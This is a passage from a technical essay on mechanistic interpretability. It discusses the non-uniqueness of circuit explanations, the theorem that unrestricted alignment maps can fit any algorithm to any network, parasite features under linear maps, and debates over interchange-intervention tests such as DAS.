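Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but one can run an approximate search repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. If so, the circuits differ more in where the computation happens than in what is computed.

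That doesn't hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the finding that explanations need not be unique. It varies the analytic choices a careful researcher could defend, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether two explanations are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose necessary and sufficient conditions for such equivalence, based on how similar the models' representations are.

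One can still search exhaustively within a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models questions that need an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. For each question he selected 12 neurons and measured the effect of overwriting each of their 4,096 subsets with values from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step. Overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common each had this effect alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. That difference is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking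 at part of the data.

### Must an explanation be unique?

The published responses mostly accept that several explanations can pass, but disagree about how much this matters. On one reading, it means researchers cannot claim to have found the network's algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are, among other things, ontic, meaning that they refer to things actually in the network. If explanations that contradict the chosen one also pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that the chosen explanation describes what is there.

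This argument is stronger against rival algorithms than against rival locations. A network may hold "at least one" in each of two neurons because one is a spare copy, and then both locations are right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from the same research unit as the XOR experiments, calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causal pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. It is then a mistake to call any one of them *the* mechanism.

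On the other reading, several explanations are acceptable as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition. It argues that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the most important level of description depends on their goals. Méloux and colleagues cite a reply from researchers behind DAS to the charge that their method could misrepresent a network's mechanism. The researchers replied in part that its explanations still allow prediction and manipulation.

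Méloux and colleagues leave open which reading is right. They think explanations may not need to be unique for prediction or control, but that having several is a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are built on different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

The comparison only fits explanations that agree on every possible experiment. The OR rule and the copying rule in the XOR circuit agree on every input but predict different results for an intervention that nobody ran. If someone ran it, at most one rule would predict the result correctly, and a pragmatist would also have a reason to prefer that rule. In Yavuz's example from a language model, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer on questions about capital cities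 by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Replacing the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Someone who had tried only the first intervention would probably have concluded that the neurons encode facts about particular cities, and would have predicted the second result wrongly.

Méloux and colleagues report that adding a preference for the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different candidate. They put more hope in full causal abstraction, which requires the high-level model to account for all low-level states and requires a causal justification for leaving any component out. IIA alone doesn't enforce this. They also suggest combining several criteria, but concede that their networks are tiny and that a unique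 explanation may be impossible in principle.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists can't avoid the issue, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. It treats an explanation as an estimate made relative to a declared set of interventions, a class of admissible explanations and a measure of error. If several explanations fit equally well, the right result is all of them.

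### A learner that returns one explanation

A method that learns the high-level model and the mapping together by gradient descent normally returns one explanation with a good score. As the counts show, a good score is little evidence about whether other explanations would also pass. In the second XOR network, such a method could place "at least one" on the first neuron or on the third, and either would pass. A complexity penalty would rule out the padded formula but would not decide between these two mappings, because they are equally large. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar case, in which a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

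An easy precaution is to run the learner from many random starting points and keep every result that passes. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest retaining only the connections that most runs select. If the runs disagree, there are competing explanations. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is unique, because the optimiser may favour one of many. It is much weaker evidence of uniqueness than an exhaustive count, which is a reason to test a joint learner on networks small enough to enumerate before trusting it on larger ones.

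When at least one candidate fits exactly, adding interventions can rule out candidates but never add new ones. A learner could next run the intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree most.

Restricting which explanations are allowed also shrinks the set, and theorems that guarantee a unique answer for learned factors rely on such restrictions. But a restriction is an assumption about the network. If a program tests only two of the 56 XOR formulas and one passes, the other 54 are still untested, and the report should mention them.

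## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

The exhaustive counts on small networks mapped variables only to groups of neurons, and many explanations still passed. DAS also allows rotations of a layer, and in principle an alignment map can be any invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, with an IIA of 100%. They also trained flexible maps on networks and got high scores even when the networks' weights were random.

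### The five assumptions

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those in which the run on the source input contains another interchange intervention. Each layer has its own alignment map, and the network's inputs and answers stay unchanged.

| Assumption | What it requires | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | Inputs made of arbitrary real numbers (text and digital images are fine) |
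| Input-injective layers | Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | Layers that discard information |
| Output-surjective layers | In every layer, some activations make each possible answer the network's clear first choice | Language models whose vocabulary is too large for their last layer |
| Matching order of computation | Each variable can have its own coordinate, in a later layer than its parents, with one coordinate to spare per layer | Small networks and long algorithms |
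| A network that solves the task | The network's answer is right on every input | Most trained networks, at least occasionally |

The proof relies heavily on the second assumption. The three-input network, with hidden units $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_3$ and $h_3 = 0$, violates it because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) produce the same activations. The wrong algorithm with $Z = x_1$ scored 32/64 on this network. A more complicated map could raise the score to at most 40/64. This is because the network treats these two inputs identically after any swap, while the algorithm doesn't.

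Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks rarely lose information in this way. They prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1 if its weights are random. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if a random weight equaled one exact number, which has probability zero. The proof assumes exact real numbers instead of the rounded ones computers use. It covers the activations at all text positions taken together, and the researchers only conjecture that the same holds at a single position.

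### The construction on a small example

A small change makes the three-input network meet the second assumption. Let $h_3$ hold a copy of $x_1$, still with no effect on the output, so that the eight inputs have eight different hidden states. Now consider an algorithm that this network clearly doesn't follow. Its variable $Z$ is whether $x_1$ equals $x_3$. The algorithm computes $x_1$ from $Z$ and $x_3$, then adds the three bits to produce the output. It gives the right answer on all eight inputs.

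The following steps build an alignment map under which it also passes every interchange intervention.

1. Number the inputs from 0 to 7 by reading the bits as a binary number. Send each input's hidden state to the point whose three new coordinates all equal its number. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, and so it also determines $Z$. Assign $Z$ to the first coordinate.
2. Swap the first coordinate. With (0, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 0) as the source, the new point is (0, 1, 1). No input produces this point, so one can still choose which activations it stands for.
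3. Work out what the algorithm predicts. $Z$ is True on the source, since both bits are 0. The base has $x_3 = 1$, so the algorithm concludes that $x_1 = 1$ and outputs $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$.
4. Let the point (0, 1, 1) stand for activations on which the network outputs 2 and which no other point uses, such as $h_1 = 1.5$, $h_2 = 0.5$, $h_3 = 0$.
5. Do the same for the other 55 pairs of different inputs, and match up the remaining points and activations in any one-to-one way.

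The score is 64/64, although the network never compares $x_1$ with $x_3$. The map is a lookup table, and 56 of its entries are the algorithm's answers to the test.

The general proof follows the same steps with infinitely many inputs. A single real-valued coordinate can give each of countably many hidden states its own code. There are also always enough activations for step 4. The network is continuous, so if one set of activations makes an answer the clear first choice, all sufficiently similar activations do too. The proof handles one layer at a time, and the spare coordinate in each layer keeps a code of everything before it. The proof assumes only countably many interventions, so it wouldn't cover a test that wrote arbitrary real numbers into the coordinates.

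### Rotations and reversible networks on hierarchical equality

To find out whether gradient descent can learn such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons unchanged, and a greedy search selects neurons for each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which is as expressive as the rotations in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network. Each of its layers adds a learned function of one half of the activations to the other half, so subtracting the same amount undoes the layer. More or wider layers allow more complicated maps.

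The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality, and it got over 99% of answers right. They then tested the three algorithms from the original DAS experiments. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

The identity map generally did worst. The orthogonal map reproduced the earlier DAS result that IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm with both equalities and for the one with only the left equality. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect for both algorithms in every layer of the network being studied. With rotations, the equalities seem easy to find early in the network and hard to find by the third layer, but this difference disappears with the reversible network.

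The IIA for the third algorithm, whose only variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near 0.5 with all three maps, which is no better than guessing. This seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA didn't exceed 0.55 even on the 1,280,000 training interventions. When they trained the map on only 1,000 interventions, it reached over 0.99 on those. The reversible network could probably memorise a thousand answers but not a million.

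The information about the first object was still present in the activations. No two of 1,280,000 random inputs had the same activations, and this held in ten repetitions with different random seeds. But in the third layer, the activations of the closest inputs with the same two equality values were on average about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest inputs with different equality values. A map would have to magnify tiny differences greatly to use the first object's identity. Under the theorem, this information counts as fully preserved. If there were a limit on how much a map could magnify differences, the information would count as practically lost, which seems a better description of what the network does.

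### Networks that cannot do the task

The most worrying results come from networks with random weights. In the first layer of an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs for the algorithm with both equalities. An untrained network has not learned to compare objects, so the map must have computed most of the comparison. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

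Sutter and colleagues found the same in language models. They tested Pythia, a family of models available in many sizes and at many stages of training, on a task called indirect object identification. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records in one variable whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then outputs the other name.

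The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, and those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With a reversible network as the map, the algorithm fitted models of all four sizes, and the fit was perfect when the weights were random. After full training, the fit for the two smaller models was worse than it had been with random weights, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which makes information harder for a map to extract.

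The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the small example suggests why an algorithm can also fit a network that can't. The network's own answers matter only in the eight pairs where base and source are the same input. In the other 56, the map determines the activations, so a network that got all eight inputs wrong could still score 56/64. In a test with thousands of different sentences, base and source are almost never the same.

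The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was near-perfect at every step, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The orthogonal map had near-perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. The effect of training was therefore visible in how simple a map could fit the model, but not in the IIA of the most flexible map.

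### Held-out inputs and untrained controls

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. In the small example, if one of the 56 entries were missing, the other 55 would not help to fill it in.

A held-out test might therefore expose such maps. Sutter and colleagues ran one on indirect object identification, with no names shared between the training and test sentences. The learned map had a low IIA on the new names, so it probably depended on something specific to the training names. The algorithm doesn't depend on which names appear, so a map that had located the algorithm's variable should have worked for any name the model can handle.

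Testing on held-out data can catch a map that has memorised answers, but it can miss one that has learned to do the computation the network is supposed to do. The scores of over 80% on untrained networks were also for new inputs. In hierarchical equality, the objects are random vectors, so practically every test input is new, and a map that has learned to compare vectors can compare new ones too.

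An untrained copy of the network is a useful control for this second problem. If a map reaches the same IIA on the untrained copy, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned. For the 410-million-parameter model, this control invalidates the eight-layer reversible network's result but not the orthogonal map's. The inventors of DAS had used the same control for rotations, with mixed results.

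This control may be too strict for flexible maps. Random networks seem to keep their inputs well separated, while a trained network can produce similar activations for inputs that it treats alike. A map might therefore be easier to fit on the untrained copy, as happened with the two smaller Pythia models. The comparison is most convincing when the trained network scores much higher.

### The same problem with probes

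Interpretability researchers had a similar debate about probes. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the network probably encodes the variable in an accessible form. If only a complex probe succeeds, it may have learned to compute the variable itself from information in the activations.

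Interventions do not protect against an overly powerful alignment map. Causal abstraction was supposed to improve on probing because it tests whether changing the activations changes the network's behaviour. But an unrestricted map can be built to write back activations that produce the predicted behaviour, as in step 4 of the construction.

Probing researchers proposed several remedies, such as checking how well a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or choosing the probe that gives the shortest description of the data. Sutter and colleagues think none settled the debate, and they expect the same difficulty when mapping networks to algorithms. They call it the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, while an unrestricted map finds any variable one looks for.

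They recommend deciding case by case. Linear maps are reasonable if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, one has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. On the Pythia results, they lean towards linear maps because the orthogonal map's score followed the model's accuracy more closely, but they admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. Even the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

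### Replies from the defenders of causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and relate it to an older philosophical dispute. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if a physical system implements a program whenever some mapping connects their states, then implementing a program is trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. The theorem strengthens the triviality argument because its mappings also preserve causal relations, at least for the interventions it covers.

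Geiger and colleagues suggest that one could see the theorem as good news, because the proof gives a recipe for controlling a network through concepts that people understand, such as "same shape". On one influential account, this kind of control is what makes an explanation good. I find this unconvincing, because the recipe requires knowing the algorithm's answer for each swap beforehand and then looking for activations that produce it. That amounts to controlling the network's output directly and describing this as control of the variable. Geiger and colleagues also concede that the required interventions may be too complex to carry out in practice.

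Their second reply is better, and they illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality, where the answer is True when both pairs of objects match or neither does. One part of the circuit, $D_2$, computes the whole answer from the four objects in a single step. Another part, $D_1$, checks whether the first pair matches, but the circuit never uses the result. Now define two new variables, $B_1$, which is $D_1$, and $B_2$, which is True when $D_1$ equals $D_2$. $B_2$ is then True exactly when the second pair matches. Described with these variables, the circuit exactly matches the usual algorithm, which computes the two equalities and then compares them.

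However, the interventions on the circuit are odd. Setting $B_1$ to True means fixing $D_1$ at True and rewiring $D_2$ so that it checks only the second pair. The theory allows this because Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) had extended it from interventions that replace a variable's equation to ones that transform the equation in arbitrary ways.

Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really run the two-equality algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain this intuition in terms of predicting behavior on new inputs. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. We would have no such reason to expect this if the child handled all four objects in one step. They argue that an algorithm helps predict behavior on new inputs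 only if its variables correspond to something "native to how the system works". This could justify a preference for linear maps. They cite an experiment in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, for example with prices in another currency.

This reply agrees with Sutter and colleagues' test on new names, and both papers require something beyond causal abstraction. But the reply doesn't give a general rule for choosing the map. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way, with the size of a vector encoding the symbol's position, which a linear search would miss. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, though they expect that the right restriction may differ between kinds of systems.

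In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), who co-invented DAS, responds to scepticism about the whole field by pointing to rapid technical progress and a growing number of success stories. This is a fair answer to people who dismiss interpretability altogether, but the theorem raises a narrower problem. A success story that relies on IIA helps with that problem only if the researchers restricted the map or tested it on suitably different inputs.

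### What a free map does to joint learning

The theorem has a direct consequence for methods that learn the algorithm as well as the map. Suppose that the mismatch term in their objective compares only outputs, that the map is free, and that the complexity penalty $\lambda C$ measures only the algorithm. For every algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ that solves the task and fits into the network, some map makes the mismatch zero. Among these algorithms, the problem reduces to

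$$\min_{\mathcal{H},\,\tau}\big[\text{mismatch}(\mathcal{H},\tau) + \lambda\, C(\mathcal{H})\big] = \min_{\mathcal{H}}\, \lambda\, C(\mathcal{H}).$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the network, so the learner would return the lowest-penalty algorithm that solves the task. It would return the same one for any two networks that solve the task, however differently they work. If the penalty counts rows of lookup tables, the learner would always return the algorithm with two equalities for hierarchical equality, even when the network computes the answer in one step.

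If several algorithms are equally simple, the choice between them is arbitrary. In the six-bit example, ten groupings were equally simple, and only the network's own passed when the mappings were simple. All ten would pass with an unrestricted mapping and a hidden layer that keeps all 64 inputs distinct.

In practice, the maps have limited capacity, so some algorithms will score higher than others, as the 50% result for the first-object algorithm shows. Such a difference may reflect how the network arranges its activations, or which functions the map can learn in the available training time. A joint learner would favour algorithms that suit its map, and the score alone wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

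Adding the map's complexity to the penalty makes the objective depend on the network again, because some algorithms need a more complicated map than others. But the learner can still make the algorithm simpler by moving part of the computation into the map. The researcher has to decide how much map complexity counts the same as one row in the algorithm's tables, and different choices can select different algorithms.

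An easier option is to fix a simple family of maps before the search, though spurious features can pass the test even under linear maps. The control also has to cover more than it does in DAS. Because the learner chooses the algorithm as well as the map, one has to repeat the whole joint search on an untrained copy of the network, not just refit the map for the final algorithm. If the repeated search returns the same algorithm with a similar score, the learner has probably found an algorithm for the task without learning how the trained network solves it.

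## Spurious features that pass the test under linear maps

Unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to any network, so researchers usually use linear maps, most often rotations. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use but that still reaches a high IIA.

Their explanation uses two kinds of direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, so each activation pattern has a single value along it. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Changing the activations along a steering direction changes the output predictably, for instance from a singular verb to a plural one. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction for one property with a steering direction unrelated to that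 property.

### Gender that appears to control the verb

An English language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose one direction, $n$, encodes grammatical number as −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural, and the model writes a plural verb when $n$ is above 0. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron, $g$, that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before.

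In one false algorithm, masculine subjects get singular verbs and feminine subjects get plural ones. Rotating the plane of $g$ and $n$ by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $(g+n)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(g-n)/\sqrt{2}$, and we assign the gender variable to the first.

1. The base, "The man next to the counter", has $g=-1$ and $n=-0.5$, so its first coordinate is $-1.5/\sqrt{2}$.
2. The source, "The woman next to the counter", has $g=1$ and $n=-0.5$, so its first coordinate is $0.5/\sqrt{2}$.
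3. Swapping the first coordinate raises it by $\sqrt{2}$. After rotating back, both $g$ and $n$ have risen by 1, to 0 and 0.5.
4. Since $n$ is now above 0, the model writes "are", as the false algorithm predicts.

Exchanging base and source leaves $n$ at −1.5 and the verb singular, again as predicted. Neither sentence has a plural subject, and the neuron whose value differs between them can't influence anything. The swap changes the verb only because the new coordinate mixes gender with number.

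### When linear maps and rotations can find such features

A linear map can read along one direction and write along another. If $r$ is the row of the map that produces the swapped coordinate and $w$ is the matching column of its inverse, the swap gives

$$h' = h(b) + \langle r,\, h(s) - h(b)\rangle\, w .$$

For a linear map, the only restriction is that $\langle r, w\rangle = 1$. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector, which limits how much of a difference in gender it can turn into a difference in number. If the gender and number directions are perpendicular, the limit is half, reached when that vector is at 45 degrees to both.

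Suppose the gender neuron were weaker, with values of −0.4 and 0.4. The best rotation would move $n$ by only 0.4, from −0.5 to −0.1, so the verb would stay singular. A general linear map could use the coordinates $g$ and $n - 1.25g$ instead. On the base input, the second coordinate is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. Swapping in the source's $g = 0.4$ and converting back gives $n = 0 + 1.25 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, which makes the verb plural.

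The general condition depends on a few distances. Let the two classes of inputs lie beyond $\delta_d$ and $-\delta_d$ along the discriminative direction, and let $\sigma$ be the largest spread within a class. Along the steering direction, let the output switch at $\delta_s$ and $-\delta_s$, let $m$ be the largest absolute value of any input, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest distance between an input and a switching point. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can find a parasite feature if the two directions are not parallel and

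$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma} > \frac{m + \delta_s}{2\delta_d}.$$

A swap between classes has to move every state past the switching point, which can be up to $m + \delta_s$ away, while a swap within a class must not move any state past a switching point. A linear map can amplify the difference it reads by any factor, so one factor that meets both conditions is enough.

Rotations can't amplify, and their conditions are stricter. They require that $\delta_d > m + \delta_s$ and that the spreads within a class along both directions add up to less than $2\gamma$. The strong gender neuron meets these conditions, but the weak one doesn't. Neither set of conditions depends on whether the network uses the property to produce its output.

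The proofs need two repairs. In them, a swap within a class counts as a success if the output stays the same, which is right only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs. The false algorithm gives the wrong answer on some of these inputs, predicting "are" for "The woman next to the counter". The theorems therefore also need the assumption that the network solves the task. The second problem is that the proof for rotations subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes states the wrong way. Adding them gives the stated result.

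### Experiments on verb agreement and addition

Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with a slightly larger class of maps, which they call rotation+linear. These maps rotate the whole activation vector and then apply an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates only. In both cases they swapped a single coordinate. They worked on the residual stream, the running vector at each text position that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

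The first experiment trained maps to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1b, a model that handles both gender and number agreement well. It used 400 training pairs and 50 held-out pairs. The score was the logarithm of how much more probable the intended verb form became relative to the original one, rather than IIA, because a sentence can continue in many ways. Rotation+linear maps had strong effects across layers, while rotations had weaker but noticeable effects.

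Two other models gave mixed results. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with rotation+linear and 2.03 with a rotation, which correspond to factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT2-medium, the rotation did slightly better, with 2.53 against 2.46. Every rotation is also a rotation+linear map, so this difference must come from training or chance. Still, restricting the map to rotations did not protect against spurious features in that model.

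The second experiment is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, one can add the ones digits, note whether to carry a one, and then add the tens with any carry. An interpretability benchmark had proposed this carry variable for Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations failed to find it. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should remove the carry and turn 91 into 81. Sutter and colleagues trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 held-out items. Rotation+linear maps passed the test, with the best result at layer 20.

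On its own, this could mean that the network stores the carry in a way that a rotation can't isolate. The researchers therefore kept the same setup and trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a number other than 10. With 3, for example, removing the carry should turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet the maps reached an IIA of at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 9. This shows that a high IIA with this class of maps is no evidence that the variable is real, though it doesn't prove that the original variable is spurious.

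They also ran two checks that were more direct. First, they moved test inputs to points all over the plane of the two linear coordinates and recorded how the output changed. The carry and no-carry inputs were separated along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by ten along the other. In the genuine case of number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Second, they removed the whole plane, which lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The network's accuracy hardly depends on these coordinates, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

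A further experiment tested generalisation on sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", where Llama-3.1-8B should judge the sentiment from the adjectives. The researchers trained a map that made entertainment nouns push the judgement towards "positive" and food nouns towards "negative". On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were absent from training, the map still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other. Testing on held-out words can't expose a parasite feature, because both of its halves are general properties of the network.

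### The earlier dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had argued since 2023 about a similar problem with subspace patching, which means swaps along a learned direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe an illusion that arises when the learned direction combines two others. One is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it can affect the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs.

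Their smallest example is a network with one input, $x$, whose three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the component along the direction that weights the first two units equally changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, so the source's value has reached the output through the second unit, which is 0 for every input when there is no swap.

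Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, once among the hidden neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that these neurons contribute little to the task. The table below gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that a swap removes. This share exceeds 100% when the preference reverses.

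| What they swapped | Hidden neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction learned by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at the site | −8% | 123.6% |

Among the neurons, most of the effect disappears when one removes the part of the direction that can't affect the output, and swapping all the neurons at once slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect survives both changes. Every direction there connects to something later in the model, so they removed the part that three attention heads known to matter for the task can't read. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the neurons' weights with random numbers.

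In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They argue that the test for illusions can reject correct answers. In the three-unit example, the third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction lies in combinations of units that cancel out in the output. They find that removing this part leaves only 20% of the unit's effect.

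Their calculation depends on how the swap is done. What is left of the direction is shorter, and they didn't rescale it to unit length, as a swap along a direction normally requires. With rescaling, the remainders of both this direction and the illusory one produce the full effect. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this example, which supports the general doubt about the test but not the claim that it rejects only the correct direction.

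Wu and colleagues also argue that the low IIA in the neurons, about 4% compared with 70% in the residual stream, is enough to show that DAS found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several components often perform one function together. They had also reported illusory directions for facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, but trained each of these directions on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction fits a dummy algorithm that returns the source's answer, much like the output copy in the three-input example. They say researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

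That advice is sound, but spurious features can still pass the test when researchers follow it. The false addition rules reached an IIA above 96% on held-out sums after training on tens of thousands of pairs, and their variable was not a copy of the answer.

Parasite features also combine different kinds of directions from the earlier illusions. A dormant direction does nothing on normal data, whereas the direction for number changes whenever a sentence has a plural subject. The discriminative direction doesn't have to be disconnected either, since the model may use gender elsewhere, for instance to choose between "he" and "she". The two directions also concern different concepts, so the claim that gender controls the verb is false regardless of the layer's geometry. Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case.

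The weak point in their account is the requirement that the two directions be causally independent. They don't fully define this, but they give two conditions they think are sufficient in general: the directions concern unrelated concepts, or moving along one doesn't affect the decision the other controls. Gender and verb number meet the first condition. The carry and the tens digit clearly don't, so the case against the carry variable rests on the checks at layer 20.

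### Swapping the whole state as a reference

The −8% in the table suggests comparing the learned direction with a swap of the entire state at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose this full swap as a reference for any learned direction at a site because it involves no training. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if swapping the other parts moves the output in the opposite direction.

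In the gender example, swapping the first rotated coordinate raises $n$ by 1, and swapping the second lowers it by 1. Swapping both gives the source's state, in which the subject is singular, so the verb doesn't change.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute such directions to the DAS training objective, which normally keeps rewarding a larger effect on the output. Training therefore favours a direction between the one in which the input changes the state and the one along which the state affects the output. On a movie-review task in six small models, the direction learned at the last state before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the whole input. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the whole-state swap at most sites, including some where the swap had no significant effect. Changing only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, removed most of the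 excess. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in the table is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

The reference works best when the base and source differ only in the property under study. Two sums with different carries always have different ones digits too, so swapping the whole state would probably bring in the source's entire answer, 29, instead of the 81 that the algorithm predicts.

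Another possible check is whether a swap creates activations the network never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured this for three common methods, including DAS, and found that the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. This check can miss a parasite feature because the feature's steering direction is active on ordinary inputs. In the example with the weak gender neuron, the linear map leaves the state at $g = 0.4$ and $n = 0.5$, which is the state for "The women next to the counter".

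### Why a learner that chooses the variable is more exposed

Sutter and colleagues consider the gender feature harmless in practice, because no researcher would propose that a subject's gender decides whether its verb is plural. A method that learns the high-level model lacks this knowledge unless someone builds it in. If a layer separated inputs by 50 properties and had steering directions for 20 outputs, the method would have 1,000 property-output pairs to choose from, and the network might use only a few dozen of them.

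The learner can also produce equations for which the mismatch doesn't show up on ordinary inputs. Suppose $Z$ stores the subject's gender, and the algorithm gives the verb the subject's own number whenever $Z$ matches the subject's gender. If they differ, it outputs a plural verb when $Z$ is feminine and a singular one when $Z$ is masculine. They differ only under an intervention, so the algorithm is right on every ordinary sentence. With the weak gender neuron and the linear map above, it also predicts the results of all 16 swaps among "man", "men", "woman" and "women".

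A penalty on lookup-table rows would rule out this algorithm. It needs 10 rows, 2 for $Z$ and 8 for the output, while an algorithm that stores the subject's number and copies it to the verb needs only 4 and passes the test just as well.

The penalty would not help with addition. An algorithm with a carry needs 362 rows (100 for the carry, 100 for the ones digit and 162 for the rest of the answer), while a single table for all pairs of two-digit numbers needs 8,100. The learner would therefore favour the carry algorithm, which would pass the test at layer 20 under a rotation+linear map even if the network computes the sum in some other way.

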